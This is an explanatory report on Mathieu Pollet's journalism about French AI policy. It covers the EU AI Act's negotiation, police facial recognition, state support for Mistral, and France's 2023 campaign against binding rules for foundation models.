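# Mathieu Pollet's reporting on French AI policy, Mistral and the Paris AI Action Summit

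## Mathieu Pollet's work as a technology reporter

Mathieu Pollet is a journalist who covers European technology policy for POLITICO Europe. Pollet was previously the France and technology correspondent at Euractiv, which specialises in European Union affairs. Pollet's reporting for both outlets includes French policy on artificial intelligence, usually as part of a wider story about France's desire to depend less on American technology.

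Pollet's posts from 2025 show a wide beat at POLITICO that includes telecoms, cloud computing, satellites, online platforms, lobbying and AI. The stories from that year closest to AI policy concern Europe's dependence on American technology and, in June, a possible delay to the EU's AI rules. Much of the POLITICO work is behind a paywall, but the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, republished three of Pollet's Euractiv articles for free. The articles, listed on CEPA's author page, *Mathieu's Content*, cover the French presidency of the Council of the EU, the far-right politician Marine Le Pen and facial recognition.

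### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act is

All three articles assume some knowledge of how Brussels works. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The draft then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Both bodies amend the draft, and both must approve it. The Council is easy to confuse with the European Council, the summit of national leaders, which does not pass laws. Much of the Council's bargaining happens before ministers meet, in a committee of the member states' ambassadors known as Coreper. Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators settle the final wording with the Commission in a closed-door meeting called a trilogue.

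One government holds the Council's presidency for six months at a time. It chairs meetings and drafts the compromise texts that the other governments discuss, which gives it some power over the texts' content. France held the presidency from January to June 2022.

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets requirements for those it classes as "high-risk" and leaves most of the rest alone. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The last trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. The law came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. Some of the rules have since changed. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the provisional deal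 to simplify them to 7 May 2026, and the Council later announced its final approval in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers train them on broad data, and others can adapt them to many uses. They are hard to classify under a law that sorts AI by use, since the same model can summarise a novel or screen job applicants. The final text has separate rules for them, under the name "general-purpose AI models".

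### French digital policy in 2022

Pollet previewed the French presidency in *Digital Dirigisme To Dominate France's EU Presidency*. Dirigisme is the French practice of having the state steer the economy. Pollet wrote that Paris wanted to rein in the big American technology companies and build up European alternatives. To rein in the American companies, it relied mainly on two draft laws. The Digital Markets Act would restrict the largest platforms to protect competition, and the Digital Services Act would make platforms more responsible for the content they host. To build up the alternatives, France wanted the EU to put €8 billion into European projects, including €1.7 billion for semiconductors and €500 million for cloud infrastructure.

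The more interesting half of the article covers objections from people who might have been expected to welcome the plan. Most French digital leaders did back it, but some feared that only the American giants could cope with such complicated rules. Francisco Mingorance of Cispe, a federation of cloud companies, warned that the same giants would capture the European money. When the French company Thales announced a "trusted cloud" in partnership with Google, the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, welcomed it, although he had called the digital giants "rivals of the states". Thomas Fauré, who ran the French software publisher Whaller, saw the deal as an open door to the Americans. Pollet concludes that a purely European cloud "may be unrealistic". The article's evidence supports this fairly well, since even Le Maire, the minister most vocal about sovereignty, did not insist on one.

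The text mistakenly uses "European Council" for the Council of the EU and calls Philippe Latombe an MEP, when he sat in the French National Assembly. Pollet also thought that talks on the Digital Services Act could run past June, but negotiators reached a deal in April, a month after agreeing on the Digital Markets Act.

The article is a well-informed preview of the French digital agenda, but it does not mention AI, even though the AI Act was already before the Council and France would spend part of its six-month presidency rewriting it. In January 2022, Pollet discussed the agenda on Euractiv's podcast, *The Tech Brief*, in an episode that also covered how the coming French presidential election would affect France's Council presidency.

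The election led to the most opinionated of the three pieces, *Le Pen and Fortress France*, which appeared shortly before the run-off of 24 April 2022. Pollet describes Le Pen's technology programme. Under it, only judges would decide whether platforms must remove content, and the state would build a free public social network if the platforms refused to cooperate. French public data would have to be stored with French or European cloud services, and only French suppliers could bid for military and security contracts. Uber drivers and other gig workers would become employees.

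Pollet's own evidence suggests that this set Le Pen apart less than the headline implies. Most candidates endorsed a "Buy European Act" that would reserve part of public procurement for European firms, from the Green Yannick Jadot to Éric Zemmour, who stood to Le Pen's right. Emmanuel Macron, criticised for letting Microsoft host French health data, promised to buy local rather than always choose the cheaper option. *Digital Sovereignty Review of Macron's Term* (2022), a briefing from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, likewise found that, except on cloud policy, the candidates' digital proposals were broadly in line with what France had done since 2017. Euronews (2022), covering the contest from the start-ups' side, expected Le Pen to struggle with the tech elite because France had reached its 25th unicorn (a start-up worth at least €1 billion) three years ahead of Macron's schedule.

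This is also the piece where reporting and argument are hardest to separate. The list of proposals is reporting, but the claim that Le Pen's programme denounces "almost all progress" is a sweeping judgment, given that the programme also promised aid to digital companies. CEPA adapted the text from Euractiv with Pollet's approval, so an editor may have sharpened some phrases. Under CEPA's standard notice, the opinions are the author's alone.

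### Facial recognition after the Champions League final

Only one of the three articles deals with AI. Pollet wrote it for Euractiv, and CEPA republished it as *Champions League Spurs Facial Recognition Debate*. It covers the debate that followed the Champions League final between Liverpool and Real Madrid, played at the Stade de France, near Paris, on 28 May 2022. The match started 35 minutes late, police used tear gas, and thousands of Liverpool supporters with valid tickets stood in line for hours. Paris was due to host the Olympics two years later, and according to *AI-Assisted Security at the Paris 2024 Olympic Games*, some French politicians claimed that facial recognition could have prevented the trouble.

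Pollet quotes only two people by name, and both favour facial recognition. Christian Estrosi, the conservative mayor of Nice, wanted to stop the CNIL, the French data protection authority, from forbidding it. He argued that police cannot safely arrest 1,000 or 2,000 fans in a crowd, but can collect them at home early the next morning if cameras have identified them. Biometric Update's *Mayor of Nice calls for deployment of facial recognition* reports that Estrosi made nearly the same remarks on the radio station Europe 1, so the quotations may well come from that broadcast. The other, Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian Christian Democrat MEP, had warned in a parliamentary debate against throwing the baby out with the bathwater.

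Pollet represents the opponents only through unnamed "privacy advocates" and official acts. In February 2021 the CNIL warned the football club FC Metz, which had tested a system to identify people banned from stadiums, that it had no right to use biometric data for this. In October 2021 MEPs adopted a resolution that called for a complete ban. Pollet writes of an "overwhelming majority"; the vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. The article gives the opponents fairly strong legal support, since a regulator's ruling carries more legal weight than a mayor's remark on the radio. But no one in it explains why scanning every face at a gate to find a few might be wrong in principle.

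Pollet reports legal details carefully. Article 5 of the Commission's proposal would have barred police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. This technology compares the faces of people walking past cameras with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer to likely matches. French and EU rules already allowed exemptions for important public interests, but Pollet notes that checking fans at a stadium entrance was not among them.

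The opening is weaker. Pollet attributes the late kick-off to attempts to use "fake tickets", which was the government's explanation. AFP's *Stade de France prepares for first match since Champions League fiasco* (2022) shows that by 2 June the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, was facing accusations of lying about this, and there were pictures of police firing tear gas at peaceful supporters. Pollet also mentions that there were too few open gates and too few staff. If those caused the crush, it is hard to see what facial recognition would have fixed.

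The article's main figure comes from the 2017 Champions League final between Juventus and Real Madrid in Cardiff, where South Wales Police used facial recognition and got 2,470 alerts. Pollet writes that only 173 were justified, "a 92% false-positive rate". That leaves 2,297 wrong alerts, which is 93.0% of the total. The small error did not originate with Pollet, as the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* also gives 2,297 and 92%.

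The bigger problem is the term. Pollet gives the share of *alerts* that were wrong, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of *people* whom the system flags by mistake. *Key performance metrics*, the College of Policing's guidance for British police forces, defines it as the number of people who are not on the watchlist but set off an alert, divided by everyone who passes the cameras. The two figures can differ widely because very few people in a crowd are on a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 100 of them wanted, and the system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 90 correct alerts and 999 wrong ones, so about 92% of the alerts are wrong, although the false-positive rate is only about 1%.

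Nobody can calculate the real rate for Cardiff from the published numbers, because they do not include how many people the cameras scanned. The BBC put the crowd in the city at about 170,000. If each person had passed a camera once, 2,297 wrong matches would be about 1.4%. If the cameras scanned fewer people, the rate would be higher, but still far below 92%.

The police are open to criticism on either figure. In Cardiff, an officer who received an alert could expect it to be right about one time in fourteen. A spectator's chance of being wrongly flagged was far lower than Pollet's wording implies. Pollet also leaves out that the force's chief constable, Matt Jukes, told the BBC no one was wrongly arrested. Sources differ slightly on the counts. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives 2,554 wrong alerts out of 2,632 for the same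 match, or 97%, and adds that wrong alerts had dropped to zero by 2022. The Cardiff figure was therefore already old when Pollet used it, and it described the force's first use of the system.

Pollet concludes that the fate of facial recognition would be one of the key questions in the final negotiations, without taking a side or predicting the outcome.

### What France sought on police biometrics, and what it got

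The French debate had already reached Brussels when Pollet described it as about to do so. In April 2022, the month before the match, the French presidency circulated a proposal to loosen the AI Act's limits on the police. Euractiv, Pollet's own outlet, was the first to reveal it, and Statewatch published the document in *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*. Under the Commission's draft, police could use live recognition to find a suspect only for offences covered by the European arrest warrant. France wanted to extend this to any offence that could bring at least five years' detention. It also wanted to drop the condition that a threat be "imminent", add the protection of physical infrastructure as a ground, and keep police and migration systems out of the public database of high-risk AI. Pollet's article mentions none of this, though it would have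 shown readers that the government chairing the talks had a stake in the outcome. Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition* reported that member states were still discussing a French compromise text on 17 June.

At home the government was more cautious. Le Parisien revealed on 23 November 2022 that the government had given up on facial recognition for the Olympics, according to *Facial Recognition*. Biometric Update's *No facial recognition at 2024 Olympics, French privacy watchdog tells parliament* explained that the Olympics bill sent to the Senate in January 2023 left the technology out but allowed other uses of AI for security. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas France* gives the verdict on trials of those uses as "limited but real operational value".

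Five days before the Le Parisien story, France's representative had told the other ambassadors in Coreper that the exclusion of security and defence from the AI Act "must be maintained at all costs". Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained the minutes recording this statement, along with more than 100 other documents, for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The campaign went on for another year. In November 2023 France wrote to the Council that police must remain able to search for a person by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, where that person is involved in violent extremism or poses a terrorist risk. The same month it joined Italy, Hungary and four other states in asking for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition.

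France got much of this. The final law lets police use facial recognition in real time where "strictly necessary", for 16 listed crimes, with safeguards such as a court's authorisation and an impact assessment. Several governments had wanted dozens more crimes on the list, so they seem to have got only part of what they asked for there. The ban on systems that infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data exempts police. The law also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but lets police and border authorities use it.

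France's largest gain is the exemption for national security, which lifts the Act's restrictions entirely. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could now freely target a climate demonstration if they have national security concerns. That may overstate the exemption, which covers only systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary policing of a protest is not obviously one of those purposes, but the state makes that judgement first, and a court may review it only much later. The lawyers and scholars whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed are similarly divided. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still apply. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussels says that oversight mostly starts after the violation has taken place.

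Forged tickets and ordinary crowd trouble are not among the 16 crimes, so the law gives police no general licence to scan fans live at the stadium turnstiles. Police could use recorded footage to carry out Estrosi's plan to identify troublemakers and arrest them at home the next morning, because the "real-time" ban in Article 5 does not cover such footage. The AI Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk and permits them under conditions.

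## French state support for Mistral and the dispute over American technology

Pollet's three free articles all date from 2022, the year before Mistral AI was founded. The Paris company is now Europe's leading developer of AI models, and the French government treats it as France's rival to the American laboratories. Of Pollet's later work, the 2025 stories on technological dependence come closest to the subject of Mistral. French support for the company is meant to reduce that dependence. The support takes several forms, and much of the money that politicians mention alongside it is private.

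### The national strategy and its budgets

France launched its AI strategy in 2018, five years before Mistral was founded. After a report by the MP Cédric Villani, the government announced €1.5 billion of public money, which the Paris AI school aivancity says was for a network of research institutes and for computing capacity for public research. The budget seems to have grown, since the OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) puts the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.85 billion, which also covered academic chairs, doctoral programmes and the Jean Zay supercomputer.

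In 2021, two ministers announced the second phase, which mixes public and private money. French Tech Journal's *French Digital Minister Cédric O Talks National AI Strategy* gives a total of €2.2 billion over five years, with €1.5 billion from the state and the rest expected from private partners. Half of the money would go to training and education, and 40% to innovation and business. The private share is uncertain. It would have to be €700 million to cover the rest of the total, but aivancity puts it at €506 million, which leaves almost €200 million without a source.

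Most of the public part came from two state investment programmes, France 2030 and the older PIA4. In May 2024 President Emmanuel Macron gathered AI specialists at the Élysée and, according to the French Ministry of Culture, dedicated nearly €2.5 billion of France 2030 to AI. Some of that money was probably already counted in the second-phase budget. A further €655 million from France 2030 followed in June 2026. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* describes this as new money for computing power, research and companies.

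Even if none of these sums overlap, they total about €6.5 billion in public money for all of French AI over the eight years since 2018. The €109 billion that Macron announced around the 2025 Paris summit consists of private investment pledges.

### Shares, contracts and the president's telephone

Apart from the strategy, the state has direct ties to Mistral through Bpifrance, the public investment bank, which owns shares in the company. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists Bpifrance among the existing investors that joined that year's funding round, and FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) lists it again for the next round. An AFP dispatch, eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), mentions an "indirect stake" of the French government but gives neither its size nor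 its holder, though Bpifrance is the most likely one. Bpifrance is one of many investors, most of them private, so its shares probably give the state some access to the company but little control.

Public contracts may matter more, since they bring in revenue. Taxpayers fund them but get a service in return. On 16 June 2026 the government began giving all state employees access to "sovereign" AI tools. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that it also barred them from using services such as ChatGPT and imposed a French model instead. The article is tagged with Mistral's name, which suggests but does not confirm that Mistral supplies the model. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a page on an investor-research site, mentions collaborations with the French military and Luxembourg's public sector.

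Macron's own promotion of Mistral costs the budget almost nothing. He has called the company a stroke of "French genius", as Fortune (2025) reported. On 11 June 2025 Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced an AI cloud service, Mistral Compute, as a European rival to those of Amazon and Microsoft. Macron praised the partnership the same day at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, according to Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron*. PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* reports that he had already phoned the heads of leading French companies to win their backing. Very few two-year-old companies get this kind of help from a head of state. The business leaders offered corporate money.

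### From start-up to data-centre builder

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch and Lample are graduates of École Polytechnique, France's best-known engineering school (École Polytechnique, *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation*, 2025). The company raised €105 million in June 2023, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). It became known for open-weight models, which customers can download, run on their own machines and adapt within the terms of a licence. It also sells proprietary models.

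Fortune noted that by early 2025 OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had each raised about $6 billion in a recent round, ten times Mistral's last one, and doubted how much political backing could make up for the gap. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued the company at more than €21 billion.

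The later valuation includes the new cash, which accounts for part of the apparent rise of about 80% in a year. FW.MEDIA calculates that, without that cash, the company was worth a little over €18 billion, about 54% more than after the previous round.

As Mistral has grown, it has gone from renting computing time to running its own data centres. It is spending €4 billion on them, with one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden, according to Euronews (2026). Microsoft has agreed to pay for some of the capacity. Mistral now has to find land and electricity, keep thousands of chips running and replace them before they are out of date. It has more than 125 customers, and Howcroft and Landauro of Reuters report that it expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026.

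### Where Mistral's models stand

Mistral Large 4, launched as a preview on 6 October 2026, is the best test so far of what the money has bought. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses only a few of its 128 "experts", or specialised parts of the network, so about 49 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves much computation, though the whole model must still fit in memory. Maier (2026) adds in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres and released the weights on 29 October.

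Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave the model a score of 38 on its index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) concludes that it cannot rival models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its biggest flaw is its running cost.

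Mistral makes bolder claims for Large 4, calling it the best open-weight model for coding and saying it also leads in defensive cybersecurity. These claims do not directly contradict the index, which measures more than those two skills, and Mistral improved the model between the preview and the release of the weights. But eleven days after that release, Maier still ranked it "mid-pack". *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Large 4 moves France up to third in the world, and adds that the publicity was more spectacular than the technology.

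### Pollet's 2025 stories and the Franco-German split

Two of Pollet's stories on Europe's dependence on American technology appeared in June 2025, the same month as Macron's speech for Mistral Compute. They were "Europe's dream to wean off US tech gets reality check", which Pollet co-wrote, and "Trump can pull the plug on the internet". Together, the headlines sum up Europe's problem, which is that Washington could cut off services Europe needs and Europe has no quick way to replace them. Mistral Compute is a fair example of the "reality check", because Macron celebrated it as an escape from American clouds even though it runs on American chips.

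Part of the other headline came true a year later. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most powerful models, and the cut-off lasted two weeks. *Should the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) treats this as one more case in a series, after American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials cut judges off from electronic services. Neither episode came close to unplugging the internet, but both showed that a political decision in Washington can stop Europeans from using an American product they rely on.

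Pollet's "EU leaders paper over splits on US tech reliance" followed in October 2025, when the 27 national leaders met in Brussels. Pascarella (2025), who covered the 23 October summit for Eunews, found that the main split was between France, which favoured a centralised approach to digital sovereignty, and Germany, which was more open to the market. The leaders' joint text included both "reinforcing sovereignty" and international partnerships with reliable countries. Pascarella reads the reference to partnerships as a way to leave room for American companies. The text had wording to suit both France and Germany, so "paper over" seems an accurate description.

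A month later the two governments held a summit on the subject in Berlin. Macron said that Europe does not want to be "the client" of American or Chinese companies and should build its own champions, according to TRT World's *Germany, France push EU to secure digital sovereignty* (2025). The German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* also calls for investment in key technologies and stronger European solutions. The two governments therefore share the goal but disagree about how far to restrict outsiders in pursuing it.

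Two practical questions have prolonged the dispute over American technology. The first is whether public buyers should have to favour European suppliers, a policy known as "European preference". The second is whether security standards for cloud services should protect European data from foreign laws, which in practice could exclude American providers from sensitive work. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) described both questions as unresolved in January 2026.

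France has since found support in the Netherlands, ASML's home country. In a joint text of September 2026, the two countries call for a cloud framework that shields sensitive data from foreign laws, for "predictable European demand" and for European action on frontier AI models (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). A company like Mistral needs predictable demand most of all. Meyers finds that the European Commission's own sovereignty package, by contrast, is mostly about reducing risk and does little to promote European strengths.

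### Is one champion worth backing?

The two weeks without Anthropic's models are the best argument for a national champion, a domestic company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign firms. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it whatever the US government decides. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

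However, a downloaded Chinese model would also keep working, and several score higher than Mistral's. Security of supply is therefore a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for Mistral in particular. To justify supporting Mistral on these grounds, France also has to argue either that it does not trust Chinese models with sensitive work or that Chinese companies may one day stop publishing their models. In the second case, Europe would need people and data centres that can train the next model, and Mistral does provide those.

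A domestic supplier should also improve France's bargaining position, since a buyer with an alternative can negotiate better terms. Mensch makes a political version of this point in Mistral's manifesto for Europe, where he blames foreign dependence for "a diminished voice on the global stage". He has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound as long as the alternative is good enough for the job. Large 4 probably is good enough for summarising documents in a ministry, but France cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers for tasks that need the best American models.

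Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) criticises the €655 million of June 2026 as derisory next to the hundreds of billions that Americans are spending, and possibly too late. If so, France is paying for third place, which may not be worth having. The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025) reported that some already saw Mistral as a measure of how much ground Europe had lost.

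Mistral is also less independent than the word "sovereign" implies. Nvidia owns shares in the company and supplies its chips, and other backers include Samsung and several American venture capital firms. Tech Policy Press made a similar complaint about the Berlin summit, where nobody seemed to think it worth mentioning that much of the investment would probably go on Nvidia chips. Kulturaustausch wrote of "French data centres crammed full of American technology".

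This is a weakness, though it would take longer to cause harm than reliance on an American cloud would. Chips that Mistral already owns would keep running after an export ban. Mistral would run into trouble when it needed to replace them or train a much larger model.

Policy capture is harder to measure. The French state part-owns Mistral, advertises it and very likely buys from it. It also helps write the European rules that Mistral must obey. A government in that position may start to mistake the company's interests for the country's. Mistral's lobbying over the AI Act in 2023 is the obvious place to look for signs of this.

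### After Macron

Macron cannot stand in the April 2027 presidential election, and Marine Le Pen leads the polls. At a conference in California on 17 November 2026, a moderator described Mistral as "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked how it would fare under Le Pen. "We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied. According to eNCA, he said that Macron had helped in the way the US president promotes American technology, and that support for AI in Europe goes well beyond party lines. He added that he had met some of the candidates and found that many "are not technical".

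The campaign so far bears out his last point, about support. *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026) reports that all five candidates who debated AI on 4 December wanted "sovereign" solutions. They disagreed about whose sovereignty it should be. Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026) describes Le Pen and the conservative Bruno Retailleau as "France first". Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister under Macron, and Raphaël Glucksmann, of the centre-left, warned that France could become a digital colony without a European single market. Édouard Philippe, another former prime minister, took a position between the two camps, preferring practical partnerships between states.

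The candidates would also fund AI differently. Le Pen proposes a sovereign fund that draws on private savings, and Glucksmann proposes a European fund. Attal proposes €200 billion of public and private money over ten years. If even a tenth of that were public, the state would spend €2 billion a year, more than twice its average since 2018.

Le Pen's plan to use public contracts to support French companies resembles the 2022 programme that Pollet described. Mistral would presumably gain orders at home, but it has customers in 20 countries, and a "buy French" rule would give other governments a reason to favour their own companies. The rule would also conflict with EU law, which generally forbids public buyers to discriminate against suppliers from other member states. France cannot unilaterally grant the exemptions from the AI Act that Le Pen and Retailleau want, so as president Le Pen would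 need the slow European consensus that she says should not hold France back.

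## France's position in Brussels on regulating foundation models

In late 2023, with the AI Act almost finished, the French government tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of it. Other reporters broke the story. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) and Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), published by Reuters, made public the document at its centre. Pollet reported on the dispute in 2025, when the argument had moved from what the rules should be to when they should start.

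France had earlier taken nearly the opposite position. In May 2022, while it held the Council presidency, it drafted requirements for general-purpose AI systems. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, the draft's definition covered open-source software. Cédric O, who later lobbied for Mistral, was France's digital minister at the time.

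### What the Parliament wanted

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position in December 2022, so the Parliament was the first to write rules with chatbots in mind. Its amendments of June 2023, available on EUR-Lex, added an Article 28b on foundation models. Before releasing one, a developer would have to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to check its training data for bias, set up a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep the technical documentation available for ten years. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, would also have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

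These duties would have applied to every foundation model, whatever its size and even if the developer gave it away, which is the best argument for the French objection. Mistral, then two months old, would have faced much the same paperwork as Google. It would also have had to foresee its model's risks to democracy without knowing how people would use the model.

During the autumn, the negotiators moved towards a graduated scheme, with stricter rules for the models likely to have the most impact. In November, France and Germany asked to drop the planned rules on foundation models entirely, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral. The Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early in response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have put the law's chances that day at "maybe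 0% or 10%".

### The joint paper of November 2023

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out the alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a short informal document known in Brussels as a non-paper. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

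The mandatory part was a model card, which describes what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it. The contents would follow developers' own best practice. The paper's examples include the number of parameters, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and would publish suspected breaches.

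No sanctions would have applied at first, and any fines would probably have been years away. If developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could have introduced sanctions, but only after an analysis and an impact assessment.

The paper also opposed a two-tier system, which is odd if its only purpose was to protect Mistral. Rinke explains that the Parliament had suggested rules that would at first bind only the major providers, most of them American, which would have exempted Mistral. The three governments feared that customers would then have less trust in the security of smaller European providers. This is a reasonable commercial argument, though the governments gave up little by making it, because the shared rules were to be so weak.

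Fortune (2023) reported that the three governments had thrown the whole law "into disarray", and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called their stance a U-turn. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the law for the Greens in the Parliament, objected in Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) that self-regulation was not enough for such high-impact systems.

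### The December deal

The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours of the last trilogue. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The most powerful models would face binding requirements, and the codes that Paris, Berlin and Rome had wanted would only help developers comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, called the deal a major victory for Big Tech because it deleted most of the binding obligations the Parliament had proposed.

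France failed to keep foundation models out of the law and got the two tiers it had opposed, but it still won most of what Mistral needed at the time. In the lower tier, little remains of Article 28b beyond its rules on documentation and copyright. The developer of an ordinary model does not have to reduce risks to fundamental rights, examine its data for bias or register the model. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model in the upper tier, OpenAI's GPT-4. After foundation models, the talks turned to police use of biometrics, where the governments did better.

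### What the law requires of developers

The final text gives every developer of a general-purpose AI model four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Developers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

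A developer is exempt from the documentation duties if it publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, but the two duties on copyright and training content still apply. The licence must let others use, modify and distribute the model, so an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, for example, would not qualify.

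Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and is serious enough to affect the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must evaluate these models, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

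The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also put a model there based on its capabilities or impact, even if its training fell below that threshold.

Engineers usually estimate the total as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. It then needs about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

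6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

That is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply, although the two models might be almost equally capable.

Only Mistral Large 4's 49 billion active parameters count in this estimate, so the model would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral appears to have had enough hardware for that. If each of the 3,800 chips it used performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent Nvidia chips, they would reach 10^25 in about a month. The tier that once held only GPT-4 may therefore include Mistral's flagship, in which case publishing the weights would not exempt it.

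The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is a first attempt to capture the most advanced models, and that which models those are may change with the technology. The number of operations used in training is fairly easy to estimate, but it is a rough guide to danger because better training methods can produce equally capable models with less computation. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, which was still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of July 2026.

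### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Mensch argued against regulating models in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on 16 November 2023, two days before the joint paper. Mensch called foundation models the "engine" behind some AI applications and said that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared them to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. The law bans the malware but not C, and Mensch saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

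Regulating applications works well for many harms. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends heavily on what an employer asks it to do and how the employer uses the answer, so it makes sense to regulate recruitment software. This approach works less well when the danger is a model's capability itself. A capable model may give someone the knowledge to write malware in C, whichever application it is in, and a ban on malware will not deter a criminal already willing to break the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the part of the law that addresses this problem, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale.

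Developers are also better placed than their customers to test a model. The developer has the training data, the earlier versions and the people who built the model, while a hospital that rents access has none of these. If the law covered only uses, thousands of customers would each have to test the same model, and most would do it badly. The European Commission gives a similar reason for the rules, saying that developers need to understand their models well so that companies further down the chain can build on them and meet their own obligations. Many of those companies are European start-ups too, and Mensch's version of the law would have shifted costs on to them.

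Even the comparison with engines is awkward, because EU law requires makers of tractor and excavator engines to get each type approved before selling it. Mensch's better argument is that OpenAI can afford a testing department more easily than a new company can. The compute threshold answers this fairly well, because a company that can pay for 10^25 operations can probably pay for the tests.

### Cédric O, Mistral and Microsoft

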